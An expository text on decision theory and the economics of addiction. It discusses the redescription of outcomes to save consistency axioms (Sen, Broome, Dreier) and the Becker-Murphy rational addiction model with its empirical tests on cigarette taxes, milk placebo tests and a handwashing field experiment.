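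The obvious reply is that the parent cares about fairness. "Ann gets the toy after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the toy because her mother picked her", and may be worth 12 instead of 10. The toss is then worth 12 too, so the parent maximizes expected utility by choosing it. The richer description also explains why she doesn't toss again after Ann wins. If she cared only about who got the toy and still preferred tossing to choosing a child herself, she would have the same reason to toss again after every toss.

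This redescription is more convincing than the one about regret, partly because it is easier to check. If the parent wants fairness, she should be just as happy to draw straws, and she should have no use for a coin she knows has two heads. But it creates a technical problem for standard expected-utility theory, which assumes that a person can rank every gamble over the outcomes, including one that gives a particular outcome for certain. Nobody can offer the parent "Ann gets the toy after a fair toss" for certain, because Ben could win a fair toss.

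### The last apple

The third case involves no chance at all. Sen imagined a guest at dinner who would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Writing x for nothing, y for an apple and z for another apple, her choices are

From {x, y}: x
From {x, y, z}: y

The guest's choices violate contraction consistency, or property α. Under this condition, someone who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The guest chooses y when z is available but rejects it when z is removed, so no fixed ranking of x, y and z fits both choices.

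We can restore consistency by describing y as "taking the last apple" in the first case and "taking one of two apples" in the second. The smaller set is then no longer part of the larger one, so property α doesn't apply to the pair. As Baccelli and Mongin point out, this achieves rather little, because the richer description would have allowed the opposite choices as well as the guest's.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more radically that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The guest's choices, for example, look odd until we know that she is trying to be polite.

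Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to answer Sen's criticism without redescribing the apple. For each set of options, they list those that a norm forbids and require the person to choose the best of the rest. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but may not take the last one. This is a good solution if we know the norm beforehand, because we can then predict from good manners, for instance, that she will also take an apple when there are three. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the norm, and a theorist free to invent one for every occasion could forbid everything except what the person chose.

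Sen's other example needs a different remedy. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He learns something about his host from the extra option. We can test this explanation by telling him about the cocaine without offering it. If the explanation is right, he should still refuse the tea.

### Maurice stays at home

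The philosopher John Broome asked in *Weighing Goods* (1991) where redescription should stop. Filipović (2024) retells Broome's example of Maurice in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. These preferences violate transitivity, the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

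Maurice can make his choices consistent by splitting "home" into two outcomes. His ranking, from best to worst, is then "home when the alternative was Rome", Rome, mountaineering, and "home when the alternative was mountaineering". This sounds reasonable, but anyone can use the same method. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. Transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choices between pairs of options. Independence would lose its content in the same way if we labelled every prize with the gamble it came from, because no two gambles on offer would have a prize in common.

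Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He also stated this as a requirement of indifference, under which a person may distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes but must rank them equally unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. Maurice meets this requirement if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb has odd feelings about particular pairings, such as a hatred of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If these feelings don't justify a preference, buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer is the same outcome as buying Fiat when Renault is, and Herb is irrational.

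This saves the axioms, but we can no longer judge whether a person is consistent without deciding what he may reasonably want. Many decision theorists had hoped to avoid such judgments. They followed David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, only in conflict with other preferences. Broome argued that this position is unstable. If every distinction between outcomes is allowed, a person may have any pattern of preferences among the available options, and if some distinctions are ruled out, some preferences are irrational by themselves.

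The judgments can also be hard to make. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It isn't clear whether feeling silly should count. If it does, we need a reason to exclude Herb's hatred of certain pairings.

Broome's rule is also a poor guide for an economist who only wants to predict behavior. Suppose a man thinks the number 8 is lucky and always buys the house with that number rather than the identical one next door, whether it costs $10,000 more or $10,000 less. If house numbers can't justify a preference, then under the rule the two houses differ only in price, and he sometimes prefers the more expensive one for no reason. An economist who includes the house number in the description of the outcome can predict every purchase.

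### What Maurice would prefer if he could

James Dreier (1996) thought Broome's rule too strict and suggested looking at what the person actually cares about. According to Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Dreier's view is that we should ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two options are related. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational, even though a philosopher could invent a good reason for them.

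Dreier also described preferences that transitivity would still rule out. Since Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering instead. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive. The parent can't make it certain that Ann gets the toy "after a fair toss", but could answer questions about that outcome in the same way.

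Philip Pettit reached a similar position in 1991, arguing that people want options because of their properties. A man may want to go to the cinema but not want to disappoint his mother, who was hoping to spend the evening with him, and the same outing would do both. On this view, outcomes differ when they differ in a property that the person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is distinct from Dreier's, since the properties a person wants are the reasons for her preferences.

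Both rules reject reasons that a theorist makes up afterwards, but neither rejects a reason merely for being silly. Herb passes Dreier's test if he sincerely likes Fiat shares more when the alternative is Renault, so Filipović thinks the rule is too weak. This is a serious objection if the axioms are supposed to tell people how to choose. It matters less to someone trying to explain Herb's choices, who can use this surprising preference to predict what he will buy next.

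Dreier's test poses a bigger difficulty for economists because it relies on what people say about choices they can't make. Thoma proposed in 2021 that a feature should count whenever believing it to be present or absent would change what the person chooses. Beck replies that the person's preferences already track these features, and that Thoma has therefore only relabelled the earlier proposals. Thoma's condition also wouldn't rule out Herb's choice of Fiat, which depends on what else is on offer. Asking people doesn't always help either. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing Allais's gambles could say whether getting nothing on ball 11 is one outcome or two.

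Mamou would leave the matter to a separate theory of how to describe decisions. On this view, decision theory starts from a description that includes everything the person cares about, and is only then used to check for consistency. Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity applies in some areas of life and not others. Transitivity could then apply to Herb when he buys shares without applying to Maurice. But someone would still have to say where it applies, and that seems to require the same judgments about reasons as Broome's rule.

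### Better off without the candy

If utility can depend on the set of options, as the polite guest's does, then according to Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, utility maximization is compatible with any behavior combined with any claim about which situations make people better off. They call the theorem behind this mathematically trivial.

Suppose a woman always takes candy when she can have candy or an apple. We can give the candy a utility of 2 and the apple she leaves a utility of 1. If an apple is all she can have, we may give it a utility of 3, because she no longer has to resist temptation, or of 0, because she misses the candy. Both functions fit everything she does, but she would gain from a ban on candy under the first and lose under the second. We can do the same for any behavior by giving the option chosen from each set any number we like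 and giving the others lower numbers. We can't learn from choices within one set how its numbers compare with those of another.

Letting her choose between the two sets may not settle the question, because offering her the choice creates a new situation, and her utility may depend on that too. Gul and Pesendorfer assumed in 2001 that if she picks the set with candy in it, she can't be better off with only the apple. Kőszegi and Rabin object that she might be happiest if someone else removed the candy, yet hate to remove it herself because that would mean admitting she is weak.

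Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that well-being doesn't depend on options people leave untouched, or by relying on common sense about what is good for them. Kőszegi and Rabin don't object to these assumptions but want economists to admit that they don't come from choices. They also think economists should sometimes conclude that people make mistakes. Suppose a woman sees a coin land heads three times. For the next toss, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She seems to think that tails is due. An economist could instead assume that she has a taste for betting on tails after three heads, but would then need another taste to explain why she bets on heads after three tails. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the mistaken belief because it predicts both bets. Knowing her belief also helps economists infer what she wants.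 If, after three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, they can infer that she likes oranges better.

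## The rational addiction model and its first tests, 1988 to 1994

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, although many smokers say that smoking is a mistake and that they would like to stop. They meant that addicts have stable preferences, foresee the effects of what they consume and follow a consistent plan. They applied the theory to work, television and religion as well as to heroin. They pointed out that if addictions needed a theory of their own, economists would have to stop using rational choice to explain a good deal of human behavior.

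Becker and Murphy kept the idea of consumption capital from Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper but changed its effect. In the 1977 paper, a heroin user takes more because each dose produces less euphoria than it used to. In the 1988 model, past use directly makes another dose more desirable. This change led to different predictions about prices, and economists soon tested some of them.

### The full price of a pack

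In a yearly version of the model, a person's utility in year t is U(c_t, y_t, A_t), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and A is a stock left behind by past consumption. The stock grows with consumption and decays at a rate d:

A_{t+1} = (1 − d)A_t + c_t.

The person chooses the plan that maximizes

U_0 + βU_1 + β²U_2 + …

within a lifetime budget. The discount factor β is the weight given to next year's utility compared with this year's. It equals 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the discount rate, so someone with a discount rate of 10% has a β of about 0.91.

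If the good is harmful, a larger stock of past consumption lowers the utility of any given amount consumed now, which is called tolerance. It also raises the extra utility from consuming a little more, which is called reinforcement. A man who has smoked for years enjoys ten cigarettes a day less than a newcomer would, but he would lose more by giving up the tenth.

A rational smoker counts the future harm as part of the price. Suppose a pack costs $2 and adds one unit to a stock that halves every year, and that a unit of stock does $1 of damage to health and earnings in each year it lasts. With a discount factor β of 0.9, the present value of the future damage is 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.5 + …, or $1.64, so the full price is $3.64. For someone with a β of 0.5, the full price is $2.67. Impatient people therefore face a lower full price for harmful goods at the same shop price.

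Reinforcement isn't enough to make someone an addict, because the full price may rise along with the stock. If each extra unit of stock does more harm than the last, a heavy smoker has more to lose from another cigarette. Becker and Murphy called a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. They called this property adjacent complementarity, and near a steady level of consumption it requires that

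(σ + 2d)R > H,

where R measures how strongly the stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and H measures how quickly the harm from another unit increases as the stock grows. If R is 1, H is 1.2 and d is 0.5, the good is addictive for someone with a discount rate of 50% but not for someone with a rate of 10%.

### Eleven cigarettes a day or nine

Suppose a smoker's stock decays at a rate of 50% a year, and smoking one cigarette a day for a year adds one unit to it. At a stock of 20, ten cigarettes a day exactly replace what decays, so he can stay there. In the simplest version of the model, which allows only straight-line relationships, his best plan is

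c = (d + λ)A − λA*,

where A* is the steady stock of 20 and λ is the rate at which the gap between A and A* grows. If λ is negative, the gap closes and he ends up at ten a day wherever he starts. If adjacent complementarity is strong enough, λ is positive and the steady state is unstable. The table shows what happens when λ is 0.2.

| Stock at the start | Cigarettes a day at first | After 5 years | After 10 years |
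|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 0 |

At a stock of 22 he needs eleven cigarettes a day to replace what decays, and he smokes slightly more than that, so the stock grows and he wants still more. At 18 he smokes slightly less than the nine he would need, so the stock shrinks. On a graph of smoking against the stock, the line of replacement cigarettes has a slope of 0.5, and the line of his choices crosses it from below with a slope of 0.7. Two smokers who look almost the same at first can therefore end up with very different habits. They have to be rather impatient, though, because λ can't exceed half the discount rate in this version of the model. At a discount rate of 10%, the gap would take at least fourteen years to double.

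If reinforcement weakens as the stock of past smoking grows, smoking can level off at a second, higher steady state, which is stable. People then tend to smoke either a lot or not at all. Becker and Murphy thought that cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern. Alcohol does not, since drinkers are spread more evenly between light and heavy use, which Becker and Murphy suggested is because alcohol isn't addictive for many people. This may well be right, but the explanation would fit any pattern of drinking unless we can identify those people by something other than how much they drink.

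A temporary shock can also have permanent effects. If a divorce or a war pushes someone's stock from 18 to 22, he keeps smoking after the trouble has passed. Becker and Murphy used this to answer the complaint that their addicts are implausibly happy. They replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They mentioned American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam, most of whom stopped after coming home, though many did not. Both outcomes fit the model as long as nobody measures the stocks. Checking whether the soldiers who continued had used the most would be more informative.

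### Why cutting down can be worse than quitting

The model's explanation of quitting all at once, or "cold turkey", depends on even stronger complementarity. Suppose each cigarette reduces a smoker's utility by 10 units through its price and the harm to her health. It also gives her half a unit of pleasure for every cigarette she smokes a day, because a heavier habit makes each one more satisfying. She never smokes more than twenty a day. At twenty, each cigarette gives her 10 units of pleasure, so she is as well off as if she didn't smoke. At ten, each gives her only 5, and she is 50 units worse off. If the price rises slightly, her best choice goes straight from twenty to zero, because smoking half as much would halve the expense and harm but reduce her pleasure by three quarters.

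This comparison leaves out the pain of stopping, which Becker and Murphy thought a rational addict would accept in return for a larger gain later. She might put off quitting while she tries chewing gum, jogging or a clinic, and might fail several times before she finds a method that makes it bearable. They saw no difference between smokers who say they want to quit but can't and single people who say they want to marry but can't. The model rules out a strong addict tapering off gradually as part of her best plan, but it puts few limits on when she will quit, since we can always suppose that she hadn't yet found the right method.

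Becker and Murphy added another stock to the model to explain binges. An overeater has "eating capital", which makes him want to eat more, and weight, which makes him want to eat less. He goes through cycles of overeating and dieting only if eating capital decays faster than weight. This is a real restriction, but it is less convincing because no one has found a way to measure eating capital.

### Next year's price

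The most useful predictions concern prices. If a smoker learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, she expects to smoke less then. A large stock of past smoking will be less useful to her, so she should start cutting down now. For the same reason, a permanent price rise should reduce smoking this year by more than a temporary one. The effect of a permanent rise should also grow over time, as the stock shrinks.

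Becker and Murphy contrasted this with a myopic habit, in which past smoking affects present smoking but people ignore the future. They thought smokers had already shown foresight by responding to health warnings. By one estimate, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the news had reduced cigarette consumption per head by 34%. Even among men aged 21 to 24, whom one might expect to ignore diseases twenty years away, the share who smoked fell by more than a third. Parental disapproval may have contributed to the decline, but this is still good evidence that many people care about distant harm. Whether smokers also consider next year's prices is a separate question that these figures can't settle.

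Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with cigarette sales per head in American states from 1955 to 1985. State taxes differ a great deal, so prices do too. The equation they derived from the model is

C_t = αC_{t−1} + βαC_{t+1} + θP_t,

where C is consumption, P is the price and θ is negative. Next year's smoking belongs in the equation because of reinforcement. If a smoker expects to smoke heavily next year, the stock she builds up now will make those cigarettes more satisfying, whereas if she expects to quit, it will only harm her. Myopic smokers have a β of zero, so their future smoking drops out. This form of the equation assumes that the stock decays completely within a year. If it lasts longer, last year's and next year's prices enter as well.

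A state whose residents like smoking will have high sales every year, which could make next year's sales appear to influence this year's. The economists therefore used prices and taxes in other years to isolate changes in past and future smoking that were unrelated to such differences in taste. They found that lower past and future prices both tended to raise current smoking, and that the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. In *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior* (1998), Michael Grossman and another economist, Frank Chaloupka, later reported that a permanent 10% price rise typically reduces smoking by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run.

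These two figures imply that smoking moves a little over half of the remaining way to its new level each year. Someone who smoked 100 packs a year would smoke 96 in the first year after the price rise, about 94 in the second, about 93 in the third and eventually 92.5. We can also use the two figures to calculate how farsighted smokers with a β of 0.7 would differ from myopic smokers with the same short-run and long-run responses.

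| 10% price rise | Fall in smoking, farsighted | Fall in smoking, myopic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanent, known a year ahead: in the year before it | 1.3% | 0% |
| Unexpected, for one year only: in that year | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Unexpected and permanent: in the first year | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Unexpected and permanent: eventually | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The last two rows show that a myopic habit also produces the larger long-run response, which economists often cited as support for rational addiction. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1920 that consumption adjusts gradually to price because people have habits. Evidence for foresight therefore has to come from what smokers do before a price changes, or from how they respond to temporary price changes.

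Murphy was fairly modest about this evidence. In *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), an interview, he put smokers' response to future prices at about 0.7 or 0.75, on a scale where 0 is complete myopia and 1 is what the theory requires, and called this a 75% victory. But the test assumes that smokers could foresee next year's prices and that legislators didn't time tax increases according to how much people smoked. If a state finds it easier to tax cigarettes once smoking has started to decline, low sales will come before high prices even if no smoker looks ahead. The equation later came under suspicion when it made milk look addictive, a puzzle Dragone and Raggi discuss in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2020).

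### Fourteen dollars next year

State sales don't show who smokes. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, published in a journal the following year, used a national health survey of individuals from 1976 to 1980, with a main sample of 14,305 people. The survey recorded how much they smoked at the time and the year before, but Chaloupka needed three consecutive years. For most people who had been smoking two years earlier, he used the most they had ever smoked regularly as a rough substitute.

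In his simplest equation for the whole sample, the coefficient was 0.486 on past smoking and 0.338 on future smoking. The ratio of the second to the first gives an estimate for β of 0.70, or a discount rate of about 44% a year, which is high but not absurd for smokers. He estimated that a 10% price rise would eventually reduce smoking by about 3% to 4%, roughly half the figure from state sales. Sung, Hu and Keeler (1992) used data from eleven western states and found a long-run reduction of 4.4%. They considered the theory at least partially confirmed.

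The estimated discount factors varied widely between groups. For people who hadn't finished high school, the factor was only 0.07, as if they valued $1 today as much as $14 next year. For those who had, it was 1, which means no discounting. For people aged 65 to 73, it was slightly above 1, as if they cared more about next year than about this one. The difference by education is in the direction Becker and Murphy would expect, but the estimates are too imprecise to measure patience reliably. For the less educated group, we can't distinguish the effect of future smoking from zero.

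Impatient people should also pay more attention to the money price of cigarettes and less to the later harm. Consistent with this, less educated smokers responded strongly to price and more educated ones hardly at all. But people aged 17 to 24, who also appeared impatient, did not respond. Chaloupka suggested that this could still fit the model, because young people have had less time to build up a stock of past smoking and less addicted people respond less to price. By 1998, Grossman and Chaloupka were citing other studies, in which the young responded more than adults, as support for the same theory. An economist can make either result fit by deciding afterwards whether impatience or a small stock matters more. Predicting how the young will respond would require estimating both in advance.

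### From 1977 to 1988

Stigler and Becker expected taxes on harmful goods, or prison for heroin dealers, to have relatively little effect on how much addicts use, but Becker and Murphy expected severe punishments to greatly reduce the long-run demand for heroin. They argued that, other things being equal, people respond more to price in the long run when a good is more addictive. Short-run responses could still be modest, which they thought might explain why so many people believed that addicts ignore prices.

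Some of this was already implicit in the 1977 model. Suppose, in its simple version, that the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5 and that each 1% fall in euphoria eventually raises euphoric capital by 1%. A 1% rise in the price of heroin then reduces heroin use by 0.5% at first and by 0.67% in the end, because users need smaller doses as their capital recovers. However strongly their capital responds, the long-run reduction for a harmful addiction stays below 1%. Grossman and Chaloupka give a typical long-run reduction of 1.35% for cocaine, which is too high for the simple 1977 model but compatible with the 1988 one.

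The two models differ here because Becker and Murphy put reinforcement directly into the utility function. Addiction no longer required inelastic demand, and economists could no longer use low elasticity to tell a harmful addiction from a beneficial one.

The treatment of time preference, which Stigler and Becker had ruled out, changed just as much. In the 1988 model, differences in discount rates help explain why some people become drug addicts and others take up jogging or religion, whose benefits come later. Becker and Murphy tried to soften the change by pointing out that people may act impatiently because they have few years left. Someone with ten years to live behaves roughly as if he discounted the future at 10% a year. But this would make old people more prone to addiction, so Becker and Murphy had to add that the old differ in other ways and that strong addicts are less likely to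 reach old age. Remaining lifespan also can't explain why two people of the same age and health differ. The 1988 model keeps each person's tastes stable over time but largely gives up the claim that everyone has the same tastes.

The 1988 model drops one of the 1977 theory's boldest claims and reverses its advice about taxes, so it would be too generous to call it a repair. But Becker and Murphy did take a new risk, because their model implies that a future price rise should already be reducing sales, whereas Stigler and Becker could explain rising heroin use by a stock that nobody had measured. In Lakatos's terms, this change is progressive if the effect is real.

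This test covers only part of the theory. Becker and Murphy set no upper limit on the discount rate, so a person who ignores the future completely still counts as maximizing utility under their definition. If future prices had had no effect, an economist could have concluded that smokers are rational and extremely impatient. Becker and Murphy themselves asked whether someone who largely neglects the consequences of his actions should be called rational.

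## Placebo goods, announced price changes and field experiments on addiction, from 2001

Becker, Grossman and Murphy found that American cigarette sales tended to be lower when the next year's price was higher, and took this as evidence that smokers look ahead. In many other areas of economics, researchers treat an apparent response to a future price as a warning that something else may be affecting both sales and prices.

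Gruber and Köszegi made this objection in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) and added a simpler one. Smokers can't respond to next year's tax unless they expect it, and state legislatures passed only 8 of the 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance. The earlier result was also fragile. The coefficient on next year's tax had the wrong sign when they used taxes instead of prices, and higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year when they allowed each state its own trend in smoking.

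### Between the vote and the tax

For a better test, they used the time between the vote on a tax increase and the day it took effect, when smokers could know about the new price without having to pay it. For 68 of the increases, the two dates were at least one full month apart.

Sales figures could not show whether smokers cut back when a tax rise was announced, because people stock up before the price goes up. In November 1988 Californians learned that the state's cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales per head jumped from 6.7 packs in November to 8.7 in December, then dropped to about 6. Californians could have been smoking less in December even though they were buying more.

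Gruber and Köszegi therefore turned to birth certificates, which since 1989 have recorded in most states how much the mother smokes. This gave them about four million records a year. They estimated

S = a + eE + nN + state and month effects,

where S is the number of cigarettes smoked per woman per day, E is the tax in force and N is the tax the legislature has passed. N differs from E only between the vote and the day the tax takes effect, so n should be zero if women ignore future prices. The estimate of n was −0.34, with a standard error of 0.14. (An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.) The average woman, counting those who didn't smoke, had 1.92 cigarettes a day, so a 25-cent increase reduced smoking by about 4.5% before anyone had to pay it. The effect was about 80% as large when each state had its own trend.

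This was much better evidence of foresight than annual sales. But women about to give birth have unusual reasons to think ahead, and prices aren't the only thing that changes when a legislature debates cigarettes. In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) repeated the test with 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009. At first they found a similar result, with a $1 increase that had passed but not taken effect associated with about 8% less smoking. When they accounted for newspaper headlines about cigarettes, spending on antismoking programs, bans on smoking in places such as restaurants, and the tobacco industry's political donations, the estimate fell to 3% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

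Rees-Jones and Rozema also found that smoking declined gradually from well before the vote, with no clear drop when the tax passed or took effect. Smokers may have seen the vote coming. The estimates are compatible with an advance response of up to about 7%, and the researchers stress that they have not ruled out foresight. They show that a fall in smoking before a tax increase is weak evidence of foresight, because the campaign for the tax could have had the same effect.

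Kaestner and Callison (2018), in *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, did not use future prices. They reasoned that a farsighted smoker who cuts down because of a tax also reduces the future damage to her health, which makes up for part of the higher price. People who care little about the future get less of this compensation, so they should respond more to the tax. So should people whose health suffers little from smoking, and people with low incomes. They studied 38 large state tax increases. Smokers who cared more about the present did respond more, and smokers seemed less addicted after a tax increase, as the model also implied. But self-rated health made no difference, and people with high incomes responded more than people with low incomes.

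Kaestner and Callison called the results "generally supportive". They suggested that self-rated health might be a poor measure of the harm from smoking, and that the ordinary effects of income might explain the last result. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results, and without them only about half of the predictions succeeded.

### A cigarette today and none tomorrow

Even if smokers do look ahead, Becker and Murphy may still be wrong about how they choose. Their smoker makes a plan and sticks to it unless she learns something new. Gruber and Köszegi kept the rest of the 1988 model but gave her a different way of weighing the future. She maximizes

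U₀ + b(βU₁ + β²U₂ + …),

where β is the usual discount factor and b is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If b is 1, this is Becker and Murphy's smoker.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 8 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm later. For simplicity, let β be 1 and b be 0.7. When she decides whether to smoke today, the pleasure counts for 8 and the harm for 7, so she smokes. When she thinks about tomorrow's cigarette, the pleasure counts for only 5.6 and the harm for 7, so she plans not to smoke it. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts for 8 again and she changes her mind. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. A naive smoker expects to keep to her plan, while a sophisticated one knows she won't and takes this into account.

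Both kinds of smoker will cut down before a price rise if cigarettes are addictive enough, for the same reason as Becker and Murphy's smoker. Economists who find that smoking falls in advance therefore can't tell whether b is 1 or 0.7. In principle, they could find out by comparing how smokers respond to price rises one month away and several months away. Gruber and Köszegi tried, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two responses.

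Other behavior does help separate the two. A smoker with a consistent plan might chew nicotine gum, because it makes going without cigarettes less unpleasant, but she has no use for anything that only makes smoking more unpleasant, since she can decide not to smoke. Yet people who want to quit often bet with friends that they will succeed, or tell others they are quitting so that failure would be embarrassing. In one study, subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

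The two models fit the same smoking data but imply very different taxes. If smokers follow consistent plans, a tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. If b is less than 1, it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put this harm to smokers at about $30 a pack, or 100 times the harm to others, and calculated that even modest time inconsistency would justify a tax at least $1 a pack higher.

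Economists have also tried other ways to distinguish the models. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2016) describes a small group of studies that ask smokers how satisfied they are before and after a new policy. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers should feel worse off after a tax increase, but smokers with a self-control problem may feel better off because the tax helps them do what they had planned. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021) devised a test that uses only consumption and price data, applied it to a panel of Russian smokers, and did not reject consistent planning. This is one of the few results in favor of consistent planning, but it doesn't confirm the theory, and the alternative they tested it against was a naive smoker.

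### Canadian milk

In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) checked the standard test for rational addiction by applying it to foods that nobody considers addictive, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo to see what happens without the drug. They used annual Canadian figures for milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes. The results cast doubt on the test, because all three foods appeared to be rationally addictive and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

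The standard test, which Becker and his colleagues used in 1994, explains this year's consumption by last year's and next year's. To see how it can go wrong, suppose that Canadians' taste for milk drifts up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with habit or foresight, and that 90% of any departure from the normal level is left a year later. If we know how much milk they drank last year and next year, a number about halfway between is a good guess for this year. The best guess of this kind, measuring C from its normal level, is

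C_t = 0.497C_{t−1} + 0.497C_{t+1}.

An economist using the test would conclude from these weights that milk drinkers are addicted, farsighted and, because the weights are equal, perfectly patient. If only half of a departure were left after a year, both weights would still be 0.4.

Becker and his colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using only the variation in consumption that prices and taxes could account for. That works if prices are unrelated to tastes. But a fashion for milk may raise its price, and Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that the test can mislead even if only a small part of the variation in prices comes from demand. It can also mislead if the economist uses more prices from other years than the equation needs. With a short series, a long list of prices can match changes in consumption by chance, which brings back the original problem.

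Dragone and Raggi argued in 2020 that economists had been estimating the wrong equation, and published the argument as *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2021). The standard equation is a first-order condition, which means that a smoker following her best plan can't gain by moving a little smoking from one year to the next. Her best plan must satisfy this condition, but many other plans satisfy it too.

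Suppose prices are constant, and let C be the number of packs a year by which she exceeds her long-run level. With a discount factor of 0.9, the condition might be

C_t = 0.4C_{t−1} + 0.36C_{t+1}.

If the smoker starts 10 packs above her long-run level, the equation allows the excess to fall to 4.8 packs the next year and 2.3 the year after, and gradually disappear. It also allows the excess to grow to 23, 53 and then 121 packs, a path no rational smoker would choose. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggested that such dynamics might explain the odd discount rates that economists, including Chaloupka, kept finding.

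Dragone and Raggi responded by estimating the solution itself, the consumption path that settles down. Their equation relates consumption to last year's consumption and to present and future prices, but does not include next year's consumption. A slow drift in taste can then make a good look habit-forming, but it shouldn't make buyers look farsighted. They estimated the equation on the same Canadian data. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in parentheses for next year's price.

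| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.09 | −0.14 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.77 | −0.48 | 0.29 (0.17) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.02 (0.05) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | −0.63 | 0.14 (0.12) |

Consumption of cigarettes, milk, eggs and oranges persists from year to year, but cigarettes are the only good for which we can be confident that next year's price affects current consumption. Only cigarettes therefore pass the new test.

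I would be wrong to call the matter closed on the strength of four goods.

The estimate for milk is larger in magnitude than the one for cigarettes, but much less precise. Dragone and Raggi also count a positive effect of next year's price as foresight, because people may stock up before a price rise. With better data, their test could therefore mistake stockpiling for addiction. Cigarettes would still pass a stricter test that required a negative effect. Dragone and Raggi checked their method on simulated series of 500 periods, but the Canadian figures cover a few decades at most. The new equation also doesn't deal with the problem that Rees-Jones and Rozema found. A campaign against smoking that comes before a tax increase would also make next year's price appear to reduce this year's smoking, and using milk as a placebo doesn't help here because nobody campaigns against it.

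Reed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status*, compared the two equations using the monthly purchases of several thousand American households from 2013 to 2018. Both regular soda and low-fat milk looked addictive under the old equation, but the new one gave no strong evidence of rational addiction to either. When they let responses differ between households, the old equation classed more than 20% of households as addicted to each drink. The new one classed 1.01% as rationally addicted to soda, few enough that false positives could account for them.

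Other work suggests that cigarettes differ from groceries. Gordon and Sun (2014), in *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, separated addiction from stockpiling, which have opposite effects on purchases. Someone who bought a lot of cigarettes last month will buy less now if she still has the packs, and more if she smoked them and wants others. Reed and colleagues report that stockpiling alone was enough to explain purchases of butter and crackers, but cigarettes required addiction as well. They also mention a study of the opium market in Taiwan from 1914 to 1942, in which a myopic habit described consumption better than rational addiction did, so economists don't find foresight in every addictive good.

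### Soap in West Bengal

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who hears about a future change. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rational Habit Formation* with handwashing, which takes some effort now and improves health later. An earlier version of the paper, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (2017), describes the design in detail. The study covered 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal. Nearly all had soap at home, but only 14% said they used it before eating. When the researchers asked why, 57% answered without prompting that they did not have the habit.

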